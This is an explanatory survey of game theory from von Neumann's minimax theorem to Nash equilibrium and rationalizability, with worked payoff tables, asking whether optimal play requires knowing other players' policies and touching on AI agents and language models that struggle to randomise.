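# Does optimal play require knowing the other players' policies? Game-theoretic models of AI agents from 1928 to 2026

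## What it means to know an opponent's policy, and what "optimal" can mean

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Economists use it to study auctions, biologists to study conflict between animals, and AI researchers to study programs that play, trade or negotiate with one another. Game theorists often look for situations in which every player is responding as well as possible to the others, which seems to require that the players know how the others behave. In practice, they often don't. A poker player cannot look up what the opponent does with a weak hand, and a trading program usually cannot read its competitors' code. The assumption that a player does know the other players' policies has no standard name in the literature, so this report calls it *strategic omniscience*. Whether optimal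 play requires it depends on the game and on what "optimal" means.

### Games, policies and best responses

A *game*, in its simplest form, consists of players, a set of *actions* for each player, and a *payoff* for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player likes the outcome. It need not be money or reflect selfish preferences. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2010) point out in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* that a player may like outcomes in which good things happen to other people. When outcomes depend on chance, the player aims for the highest *expected payoff*, the average payoff over outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

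In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second player: heads | Second player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| First player: heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First player: tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

(Many textbooks give the loser −1 instead. Shifting or stretching a player's payoff scale changes nothing about which choices are better, and in both versions one player's gain is the other's loss.)

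In the *prisoner's dilemma*, the police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet, or defect by confessing. The numbers are rewards, so higher is better.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *policy*, which game theorists more often call a strategy, is a rule that gives a player's next action, or the probability of each action, for every history the player can observe. In a game of one round there is no history, so a policy is either a single action (a *pure* strategy) or a set of probabilities over actions (a *mixed* strategy), such as playing heads 60% of the time. In a game of many rounds, a policy can depend on what happened earlier. Under *grim trigger*, a well-known policy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a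 player cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round.

A *best response* to the other players' policies is a policy that earns at least as much against them as any other policy would. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because whichever sides the players show, one of them would gain by switching. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which leaves each indifferent between the two. An ε-best response earns at most ε less than a best response, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium every player uses an ε-best response. Mutual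 cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an ε-Nash equilibrium only when ε is at least 2, because a player who switches to defection raises their payoff from 3 to 5.

### Five things a player might know

A player can know one part of a game but not another. One part is the rules: who is playing, which actions they have, and what outcome each combination of actions produces. Another is the other players' payoffs. A bidder may know the rules of a painting auction perfectly and have no idea what the painting is worth to another bidder. A third is the other players' past actions. A chess player sees all of these, but a Battleship player can't see the opponent's first move, which is placing the ships.

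Knowing the others' *policies* means knowing much more than any of this. A policy covers situations that have never come up, so a record of play doesn't fully determine it. Suppose the other player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has cooperated for a hundred rounds. They could be playing grim trigger, or they could be cooperating unconditionally. The two policies differ only after a defection, and if the opponent is playing grim trigger, defecting to find out ends cooperation permanently.

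Lastly, a player might know the outcome of the others' randomising. Suppose an opponent in matching pennies tosses a weighted coin and shows whatever comes up. A player who knows the weighting knows the opponent's policy, but one who has also seen the coin land knows more than the policy and wins every round.

This assumes that the opponent really tosses a coin, which is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a long-running disagreement about whether players with mixed strategies actually randomise, or whether the probabilities express other people's uncertainty about a choice that involves no randomness. On the second view, a player who learned the opponent's full rule would know which action the opponent would take.

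Researchers who design learning programs have to settle these questions before they can state a problem. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, ask whether the agents know the game, whether they see one another's actions or only their own rewards, and whether they "perhaps magically" see one another's mixed strategies. They concentrate on the case where the agents know the game and see one another's actions but don't know the opponent's strategy in advance.

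### What "complete information" covers

*Complete information* concerns only a game's rules and payoffs. In *Preliminaries*, a chapter of his textbook *Game Theory*, Steven Tadelis lists four things that must be common knowledge: the possible actions of all the players, the possible outcomes, how each combination of actions produces an outcome, and every player's preferences. (A fact is *mutual knowledge* if everyone knows it, and *common knowledge* if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.) The list does not include the players' chosen strategies, and in the same chapter each player chooses a strategy without knowing what the others have chosen.

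Some reference works list the players' "strategies" among the things that are common knowledge in a game of complete information, where the word must mean the strategies each player can choose from, not the one each player chooses. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, more carefully described incomplete information as uncertainty about such things as the payoff functions, the strategies *available* to the various players, and the information that other players have. In chess, for example, both players know the rules and what each side wants, and both see every move, yet neither knows what the other will do next.

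The confusion is understandable, because the usual analysis of games with incomplete information assumes that all players choose optimally given what they know, and that no player considers that another might not. Under this assumption, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a player who learns the others' payoffs becomes certain, and correct, about which choices are rational for them. Knowing payoffs can then partly substitute for knowing policies. But Harsanyi's formalism does not require this assumption, and even with it, a player may have to guess which of several rational choices an opponent will make.

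### A game with known opponents is a single-agent problem

If a player knows the others' policies, the difficulty peculiar to games disappears. Shoham and Leyton-Brown illustrate this with Alice, who can go to a club, go to the cinema or stay at home. Bob, whom she can't stand, is at the club on 60% of evenings and at the cinema on the rest. Her friend Carol is at the club 25% of the time and otherwise at the cinema. Averaged over where Bob and Carol might be, Alice's payoff is 51.75 for the club, 46.75 for the cinema and 50 for home, so she goes to the club. The calculation treats Bob and Carol as chance events, like the weather. The difficulty arises when Bob has preferences about meeting Alice and acts on them.

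The general recipe is the same. Write *u*(*a*, *b*) for the player's payoff when the player takes action *a* and the others take the combination of actions *b*, and σ(*b*) for the probability that their policies produce *b*. The expected payoff of *a* is then

Σ_b σ(*b*) · *u*(*a*, *b*),

which is one number for each action, and the player picks the action with the largest. A mix of actions earns the average of what its parts earn, so there is always a pure best response. Against an opponent whose policy one knows, there is never any need to randomise.

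Games that unfold over time work in much the same way. The single-agent model here is the *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the agent's action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that if the other players' policies depend only on the current state, the remaining player faces exactly such a process, and its optimal policy is a best response to them. If the others have a finite memory, the state must also include the contents of that memory. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move, needs only two states, "will cooperate next" and "will defect next". *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that some best response to opponents with bounded memory uses only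 that same bounded memory, so a player gains nothing by remembering more, even if it could remember everything.

Engineers use this reduction routinely. Policy-space response oracles, a family of training methods that builds a pool of policies for each player, repeatedly computes a best response to a mixture of the policies found so far. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes doing this by fixing the opponents, absorbing their behaviour into the environment, and solving the resulting single-agent problem. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls that problem the player's "subjective environment".

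Garrido-Merchán also warns that the reduction fails when the other agents are learning at the same time, because the process the player is trying to solve keeps changing. But a learning rule specifies an action for every history, so in the broad sense it is a policy too. A player who knew the whole rule would still face a single-agent problem, with the entire history as the state, although the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Someone who knows only how a learner plays today does not know its policy in this sense, and may be badly wrong about how it will play next week.

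### What the knowledge is worth

In matching pennies, suppose the second player shows heads 70% of the time, independently in every round. If the first player shows heads with probability *p*, the coins match with probability 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), which is 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This is largest at *p* = 1, so a player who knows the opponent's policy shows heads every time and earns 0.7 a round. A player who mixes evenly earns 0.5 against any opponent, so knowing this opponent's policy adds 0.2 a round. Copying the opponent's frequencies earns only 0.58. A player who could see the opponent's coin before choosing would earn 1.

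The 0.7 carries a risk that the 0.5 does not. If the player has the bias backwards and the opponent shows heads 30% of the time, always showing heads earns 0.3. If the opponent finds out and switches to tails, the player earns nothing.

Current AI systems often have biases that an opponent can exploit. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), language models without a randomising tool played nearly pure strategies in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. When told to follow particular probabilities, they usually just chose the more likely action. A model told to show heads 70% of the time would therefore probably show heads nearly always, and an opponent who knew this would win far more than seven rounds in ten. With an external randomiser, every model followed its instructions closely, though some declined to use the device as their own prize rose. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had already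 documented the same difficulty with requested probabilities. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), the opponent in rock-paper-scissors was a simple program that could query the model before choosing its own move, which comes close to knowing the model's policy. Models with further training to make them helpful and safe generally did worse against it than base models, which have only learned to predict text.

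In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, knowing the opponent's policy does not improve the player's payoff. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. If the opponent cooperates with probability *r*, defecting earns 1 + 4*r* on average and cooperating earns 3*r*, so defecting always earns 1 + *r* more. Knowing *r* would help the player predict their payoff, but defecting would still be the best choice.

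Knowing the opponent's policy becomes valuable again when the game is repeated. Suppose the discount factor is 0.6, so each round counts for 0.6 times as much as the one before. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the best policy is to defect every time, for a total of 12.5. Against grim trigger, cooperating throughout earns 7.5, while defecting earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 6.5, so it is better to cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperation is a best response to grim trigger whenever the discount factor is at least one half. Against tit-for-tat, the best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, which earns about 7.8 against 7.5 for steady cooperation. A player who has only ever cooperated cannot tell these three opponents apart, even though each calls for a different policy.

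### Optimal by which standard

For a single agent, an optimal policy is one with the highest expected payoff. Shoham and Leyton-Brown conclude that with several agents the notion "is not meaningful", since the best strategy depends on what the others choose. That is slightly too strong as a general claim, because defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is optimal whatever the other player does. But it is true of matching pennies, where always showing heads is the best policy against one opponent and the worst against another.

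Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each throw a third of the time. A player who follows it breaks even on average against any opponent, but Shoham and colleagues observe that this strategy does not win tournaments. The winner of the 2005 championship in Toronto, which had 495 entrants, said he succeeded by reading his opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues admit that the example is partly a joke, and they expect that two players who met for long enough would drift towards the equilibrium.

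At least five standards of optimality are in use. A policy may be a best response to the other players' actual policies, which is the only one of these standards that refers to those policies directly. It may be a best response to the player's beliefs about the others, however well founded those beliefs are. It may give the best guarantee, the highest expected payoff the player can secure whatever the others do. It may have low regret, earning nearly as much over many rounds as the best fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. Or it may be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which case it is a best response as long as the other players play their parts of the same equilibrium.

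## From 1928: the minimax theorem and play that is safe against any opponent

One way to handle an unknown opponent is to choose a policy that does well even if the opponent knows it. The mathematician John von Neumann developed this idea in a paper on parlour games, which he presented in Göttingen in December 1926 and published in 1928. He asked how one of several players should play to get the best possible result. As Kjeldsen recounts in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), von Neumann fully answered this question only for two-player *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

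### When one player has found out the other

Suppose a row player picks top or bottom, a column player picks left or right, and the column player pays the row player the amount shown. A negative amount means the row player pays.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

To find what a player could count on in such a game, von Neumann supposed that the opponent knew the player's choice, though the rules forbid this. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed this idea into two auxiliary games. In the *minorant* game, the row player chooses first and the column player sees that choice before answering. In the *majorant* game, the order is reversed. The value of the real game, in which neither player sees the other's choice, should lie between the values of these two games, since a player who moves second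 can always ignore what they have seen.

In the minorant game, the column player answers top with right, which gives the row player −1, and answers bottom with left, which gives the row player −2. The row player therefore picks top and gets −1, the largest of the row minimums, or *max-min*. In the majorant game, the row player answers left with top and gets 3, or answers right with bottom and gets 1. The column player therefore picks right, and the row player gets 1, the smallest of the column maximums, or *min-max*. So with pure strategies, the row player gets 2 more by finding out the opponent's choice than by having its own choice found out.

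Some games have no such gap. If the bottom-right cell were −2 instead of 1, both auxiliary games would end at top and right, with the row player paying 1. Each player could announce their choice in advance without doing any worse.

### Why mixing makes the knowledge worthless

Von Neumann closed the gap by letting the players choose probabilities instead of actions. If the row player plays top with probability *p*, they earn 5*p* − 2 on average against left and 1 − 2*p* against right. The first amount rises with *p* and the second falls, so the worse of the two is highest where they are equal, at *p* = 3/7. There the row player earns 1/7 on average whatever the column player does. By the same calculation, the column player can hold the row player to 1/7 on either row by playing left with probability 2/7 and right with probability 5/7.

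The *minimax theorem* says that the two sides always meet in this way. Write *V*(*x*, *y*) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the mixed strategy *x* and the column player uses *y*. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies,

max_x min_y *V*(*x*, *y*) = min_y max_x *V*(*x*, *y*).

The common number is the *value* of the game. The left side is the row player's *security level*, the highest expected payoff they can guarantee, and a strategy that achieves it is a *maximin* strategy. Von Neumann's proof covered a wider class of payoff functions than this one. He reduced the problem to the case where each player controls a single number, then showed that a saddle point always exists, meaning a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The 1944 book has a different proof, according to *Von Neumann, Ville, and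 the Minimax Theorem*.

In the worked game, a column player gains nothing from learning that the row player mixes with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7, because left and right both give an average loss of 1/7. In larger games, some replies to an optimal mix may be worse than others, so a player who knows the mix can avoid the bad ones. But even the best reply gives that player only the value of the game, which they could have secured without knowing anything about the opponent. In *Game Theory, Alive*, Karlin and Peres (2015) state the theorem's guarantees as holding even if each player knows the other's strategy.

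This protection holds even if the column player knows the policy, as long as they can't see which row came up before they choose. If they could, they would collect 1 whenever the top row came up and 2 whenever the bottom row did, or 11/7 on average. Language models that can't randomise on their own are vulnerable in much the same way.

In two-player zero-sum games, safe strategies are also equilibrium strategies. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that the strategies in any Nash equilibrium are maximin strategies, and that any pair of maximin strategies is an equilibrium. The players don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play, since every combination of equilibrium strategies gives the same payoff.

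### What safety leaves unearned

In the worked game, 1/7 is also the most that the safe mix can earn. If the column player picks left and right equally often, top earns 1 on average, seven times as much. The row player doesn't need to know the exact frequencies, because top is the better row whenever the column player picks left more than 2/7 of the time. But always choosing top gives up the guarantee, and it loses 1 a round if the column player switches to right.

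A safe strategy profits more reliably from mistakes in larger games. If we add a third column in which the column player loses 2 in either row, the safe mix stays the same, but it now wins 2 whenever the column player mistakenly chooses that column. Programs that compute approximate minimax strategies for poker win this way, without a model of the people they are playing.

Whether a player should settle for the guarantee depends on what she believes about her opponent. The essay *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* gives the usual argument for minimax. If Alice believes that Bob's beliefs and actions are rational, she expects no more than the value of the game from any strategy and at least that value from minimax, so minimax is at least as good as anything else she could play. The argument gives her no reason to play minimax if she believes Bob is careless. The essay acknowledges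 that it also doesn't extend to non-zero-sum games or games with more than two players, where other players are not generally trying to minimise her payoff.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler questioned minimax play even in two-player zero-sum games, when the game has several moves. Their *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972) gives examples that they believed "cast doubt" on it. The paper reopened matters that *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* describes as long considered settled. A simplified poker hand shows one way such a doubt can arise. Two players each put 1 into the pot. The first draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, looks at it, and either folds or bets 1 more. If the first player bets, the second folds or calls. After a call, the first player wins with a high card and loses with a low one.

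The second player gets the best guarantee by calling two-thirds of the time, which limits their average loss to 1/3 a hand. Once the first player has bet, though, the worst case is that they bet only on high cards. Calling then loses 2 and folding loses 1, so folding is safest. Yet a second player who always folded would lose 1 on every hand to someone who always bet. What counts as safe play therefore depends on whether the player considers the worst case before the cards are dealt or after a bet.

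### The price of suspicion when interests overlap

In a *stag hunt*, two hunters each choose between hunting stag, which takes both of them, and hunting hare, which either can do alone.

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| First hunter: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who goes for stag with probability *p* earns 3 + *p* if the other hunts stag and 3(1 − *p*) if the other hunts hare. The second amount is never the larger, and it is highest at *p* = 0. The safe policy is therefore to hunt hare, which guarantees 3. Two hunters who follow it get 3 each, but they would get 4 each if both hunted stag.

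Here it helps to know the other hunter's policy, but a rough idea is enough. If the other hunts stag with probability *r*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*r*, which is more than the 3 from hunting hare whenever *r* is above 3/4. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria, so it also matters that the hunters expect the same one. If one hunts stag while the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets nothing. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, concluded more generally that players in non-zero-sum games may find strategies with higher payoffs than maximin, but need restraint and cooperation to benefit from them.

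A hunter who plays safe guards against a partner who would give up a stag just to leave the hunter hungry. That suspicion is reasonable in a zero-sum game, where harming the opponent is the same as helping oneself, but in a stag hunt the partner would have to give up 1 unit of payoff to do the harm. The maximin calculation uses only the player's own payoffs, so it doesn't show whether carrying out a threat would help or hurt the other player.

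*Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) shows how badly maximin play can go wrong. Ismail starts with a two-player game in which one player can guarantee a payoff of 3 and the other can guarantee 4. He then gives each player an extra action, "trick". A player who chooses trick gets 0, and an opponent who responds with one of the original actions loses a tiny amount. Trick is now the only action that guarantees at least 0, so a maximin player chooses it and gets 0. The original equilibrium, which gives the players 3 and 4, is still an equilibrium because a player who switched to trick would get 0. Ismail instead judges each pair of strategies by the worst that could happen to a player if the other deviated only when they gained by it. This rules out spiteful deviations but requires the player to know the other's payoffs.

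In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least its equilibrium payoff, but with three players it may not, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose three people each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the other two. Everyone choosing heads or tails with equal probability is a Nash equilibrium, and each player's expected payoff is 0. But if two of them always show heads while the third keeps mixing evenly, the third pays 2 half the time and so loses 1 a round on average. No other mix guarantees more than −1, since the other two could both always show heads or both always show tails. A player who knew that the others always showed heads could avoid the loss by doing the same.

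### An equilibrium that pays no more than safety

Equilibrium strategies can also lack a guarantee in two-player games that are not zero-sum. The following example comes from a 1985 paper by Aumann. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to mix evenly, and each then expects 3. But the row player's even mix earns 3 only if the column player also mixes evenly. It earns 4 against a column player who always picks left and 2 against one who always picks right. If the row player instead picks top three-quarters of the time, they earn 6 − 4 × 3/4 = 3 against left and 4 × 3/4 = 3 against right. This safe mix gives the row player the same 3 as the equilibrium, whatever the column player does. The column player can likewise guarantee 3 by picking left a quarter of the time.

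The row player's even equilibrium mix keeps the *column* player indifferent, so working it out requires the column player's payoffs, while the safe mix requires only the row player's own. Aumann thought it "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" in such circumstances. He and Maschler had discussed another game of this kind in 1972, which Ismail gives in an equivalent form. According to Ismail, they did not know what to recommend, but maximin seemed preferable.

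Harsanyi took a firmer position and defended maximin as the rational choice in such games, according to *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026). He called the games "unprofitable" because equilibrium play earns no more than mutual maximin. On this view, players should not play the equilibrium even when they know the whole payoff table.

Safe play by one player gives the other no reason to play safe. If the column player uses their safe mix, top earns the row player 3.5, so a row player who knew this would drop the safe mix and always play top. A column player who knew that the row player was playing safe would always pick left, for 4.5. If both act on such predictions, they play top and left, and the row player gets 2. A safe player avoids that outcome by not trying to exploit the other's caution. So maximin is a reasonable policy for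 a player who doesn't know what the other will do, but if both players expected it and responded optimally, neither would play it.

### Safe play as a design for AI agents

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz saw a practical opportunity in Aumann's example. An agent that plays its part of an equilibrium can do badly if the other agents are faulty, irrational or playing a different equilibrium. If the agent can guarantee itself the equilibrium payoff without relying on the others, its designer has a good reason to choose the strategy that does so. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, work he first presented in 2002, Tennenholtz (2011) asks how often such a guarantee is possible.

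One of his examples has two agents that each send a message along one of two communication lines. Suppose the fast line is worth 100 to an agent that has it to itself, the slow line is worth 80, and sharing a line halves its worth to each. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent uses the fast line two-thirds of the time and expects about 66.7. An agent that follows this policy expects only 60 if the other always uses the fast line. An agent that uses the fast line four-ninths of the time expects about 66.7 whatever the other does.

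Tennenholtz proves that the same thing happens in every game with two players and two actions each, as long as no action dominates another, an agent's two actions never give it the same payoff against the same choice by the other, and the agent's safe strategy is mixed. In a mixed equilibrium, the column player mixes so that the row player is indifferent between the rows. A column player who wanted only to hold the row player's payoff down would choose the same proportions. By the minimax theorem, the lowest payoff this opponent can hold the row player to is exactly what the row player can guarantee, so the row player's equilibrium payoff equals that guarantee.

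The result fails when the safe strategy is pure. In Tennenholtz's counterexample, the safe action guarantees a player 50, while the only equilibrium gives that player 52. The loss is small in this example, but the argument does not guarantee that it will be small in other games.

Safe play also looks better when compared with the mixed equilibrium than with the message game's other two equilibria, in which one agent takes the fast line and the other takes the slow one. The agent on the fast line then gets 100 and the other gets 80, both more than the safe payoff of 66.7. Two agents that can settle who uses which line have no reason to accept the safe payoff. Similarly, in Tennenholtz's example, two voters must agree on a leader and get nothing if they disagree. If agreement is worth 1 to each voter whichever leader they choose, safe voting guarantees each of them 1/2, as much as the mixed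 equilibrium but half of what they would get by agreeing.

When a safe strategy guarantees less than the equilibrium payoff, Tennenholtz measures how close it comes. A strategy is *C-competitive* if, as the number of players grows, it guarantees at least 1/*C* of the equilibrium payoff. When many agents share two lines and the slower line is at least half as good as the faster, there is a 9/8-competitive strategy, which guarantees about 89% of that payoff. If the slow line can be arbitrarily slow, the guarantee falls to 75%. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, a bidder can guarantee about 37% of their expected equilibrium payoff.

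The auction guarantee depends on some knowledge of the other bidders. Tennenholtz assumes that the bidder knows the probability distribution of the others' valuations and that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. Without the second assumption, a rival could always bid higher, and the bidder could guarantee nothing. *Rational Competitive Analysis*, also by Tennenholtz, makes this kind of assumption explicit by replacing an arbitrary environment with other agents who obey some minimal rationality constraints. Such assumptions are useful in practice because an agent's designer may know nothing about a rival's policy and still be confident that the rival won't pay 200 for something worth 100.

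### When two safe players do better than any equilibrium

In Aumann's example, safe play matches the equilibrium payoff. Hargreaves Heap and Seven have since shown that two maximin players can do strictly better than in every Nash equilibrium of their game. Maximin guarantees a minimum, but a safe player's payoff also depends on the opponent, and two safe players may give each other high payoffs. The following game is symmetric, and the numbers are the payoffs to the player choosing the row.

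| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Action A is the safe choice and guarantees 3. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time and expect about 3.67. Two safe players get 5 each by both choosing A. When a safe player meets an equilibrium player, each expects about 3.67, so if players of both kinds meet at random, the safe players get more on average.

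Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that whenever both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, there are games in which mutual maximin beats every equilibrium and still does so after any small enough change in the payoffs. Their result is a reply to a common evolutionary argument that competition will eliminate any decision rule other than maximising one's own payoff. It doesn't make maximin a best response, because a player who knew that the other would choose A would choose C and earn 6, leaving the safe player with the guaranteed 3.

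## From 1950: what players must know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium

John Nash introduced his idea of equilibrium in the doctoral thesis he submitted at Princeton in May 1950. Von Neumann had solved games between two players with opposed interests. Nash's definition covers any number of players with any mix of interests, and he proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Players' choices can form an equilibrium even if the players know nothing about one another, so Nash also had to explain why anyone should expect players to reach one.

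### Nash's two explanations

Nash gave two explanations in the last pages of his thesis. He published neither elsewhere, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when he received the Nobel Prize.

One explanation concerns how a theorist could predict the play of rational people. Nash assumed that there is only one rational prediction, that the players can deduce it, and that knowing it gives none of them a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium meets the last condition. If a theory predicted that both players in matching pennies would show heads, the second player could work this out and would show tails. Such players know one another's policies because they can deduce them. To do so, they must know the full structure of the game, and the game must have a single solution. In the stag hunt, where both hunting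 stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, a hunter who has deduced every equilibrium still can't tell what the other will do. Nash called this explanation "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

The other explanation, which Nash called "mass action", requires much less of the players. It assumes a large population for each position in the game, with chance picking one member of each population for every round. The players may know nothing about the game's structure and may be poor at reasoning, but they learn each action's average payoff from experience. If the share of people using each action is stable, and people use only the actions with the highest average payoff, those shares form an equilibrium. In matching pennies, half of each population could always show heads and the other half always tails, so that no one randomises or learns their next opponent's policy.

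This explanation assumes that the shares settle down. At the seminar, the economist Jörgen Weibull said that a resting point must be an equilibrium if people move towards actions with above-average payoffs, including actions that nobody currently uses. It need not be one if people only imitate one another. If everyone cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, they will go on cooperating because there is no defector to copy. If every action has some users at the start, and some action with an above-average payoff always gains users, the shares can settle only at an equilibrium, though they may never settle.

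The first explanation became standard, while the second remained largely unknown for decades, although biologists studying animal conflict arrived at a similar idea independently. This helps explain why economists came to read equilibrium as an assumption about knowledge. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson wrote that Nash's equilibrium "supposes that strategies are 'common knowledge' among the players". Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, found that the players usually need to know less than this. They list more than a dozen statements like Kreps and Wilson's, including two of their own. The stronger requirement is tempting because each player seems to play their part only because the other does, and so on without end.

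### What rationality alone excludes

Suppose the players know the payoffs, each of them is rational, and they all believe this, believe that the others believe it, and so on. "Rational" here means only that a player maximises expected payoff given their own beliefs. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently concluded that such players need not end up in an equilibrium. Bernheim added that a player may have many reasons to choose an equilibrium strategy, but rationality alone doesn't require it. Both call a strategy *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the others, where that belief allows only strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of the same kind.

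In matching pennies, this rules out no choice by either player. The first player, who wants the coins to match, can show heads if they expect the second to show heads. The second would show heads if they expected the first to show tails. The first would show tails if they expected the second to show tails, and the second would show tails if they expected the first to show heads, where the chain began. Each step is a rational choice by someone who believes the other is rational. But if both players are certain of their predictions, one of them must be wrong.

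In other games, common belief in rationality removes some strategies and then stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example, with Ann's payoff first in each cell:

| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Bob does better with left than with right whatever Ann does, so he won't choose right. Ann would choose bottom only if she thought Bob might choose right, so she won't choose it once she has ruled that out. The remaining four combinations are all possible. If Ann expects left and Bob expects middle, she plays top and he plays centre, and they get 1 each instead of 3. Both are rational and commonly believe that they are, but the outcome is neither of the game's pure equilibria.

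Repeatedly removing strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do leaves exactly the outcomes that are compatible with common belief in rationality. With three or more players, this holds only if a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. In the prisoner's dilemma, one step removes cooperation, so the players need no knowledge of each other's policies. In matching pennies and the stag hunt, no strategy can be removed.

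### Rational players who know the others' choices

The simplest way to guarantee an equilibrium is to assume that each player knows the others' choices. Aumann and Brandenburger begin with the "preliminary observation" that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then the choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows because a rational player with this knowledge picks a best response to the others' choices, and an equilibrium requires only that every player does so.

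This condition is close to strategic omniscience, but the players don't have to know one another's payoffs, that the others are rational, or that the others know what they know. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with two players, Rowena and Colin, who each choose C or D. They get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing if their choices differ. In the example, both choose D, and each is certain that the other will. But Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin considers her equally likely to choose C or D. If Colin believed that, he would expect 1 from C and only 0.5 from D, so choosing D would be irrational. Rowena therefore doubts both that Colin knows her choice and that he is rational, yet their choices still form a Nash equilibrium.

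Two rational players in matching pennies therefore can't both know which side the other will show, since no pair of pure choices is an equilibrium. If the players actually toss coins, the observation still holds, but they have to know each other's probabilities, not how the coins will land.

### Two players who know each other's expectations

In Aumann and Brandenburger's main results, players do not randomise, and a player's mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about what that player will do. Harsanyi had given one justification for this view in 1973. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in a way that only that player observes. Each player then chooses a pure strategy but appears to the others to randomise. As the variations shrink, this apparent randomising approaches a mixed equilibrium of the original game. The result covers almost all mixed equilibria.

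A player's *conjecture* is the set of probabilities that player assigns to what the others will do. By Theorem A, if two players know each other's payoffs and conjectures, and know that both are rational, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Knowing something here means assigning it probability 1.

The proof starts with any action of Rowena's that Colin thinks possible. Colin knows her payoffs, her conjecture about what he will do, and that she is rational, so he thinks the action possible only if it is a best response to her conjecture. By the same argument, every action of Colin's that Rowena thinks possible is a best response to his conjecture about her. If we read the two conjectures as mixed strategies, each is therefore a best response to the other.

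Matching pennies shows how restrictive these conditions are. Suppose the first player, who wants the pennies to match, expects the second to show heads with probability 0.7, and the second player knows this. The second player can then work out that the first will show heads, and will show tails to avoid a match. But the first player knows what the second expects, so they can predict tails and can't still think that heads has probability 0.7. The same reasoning rules out every conjecture except equal probabilities for heads and tails.

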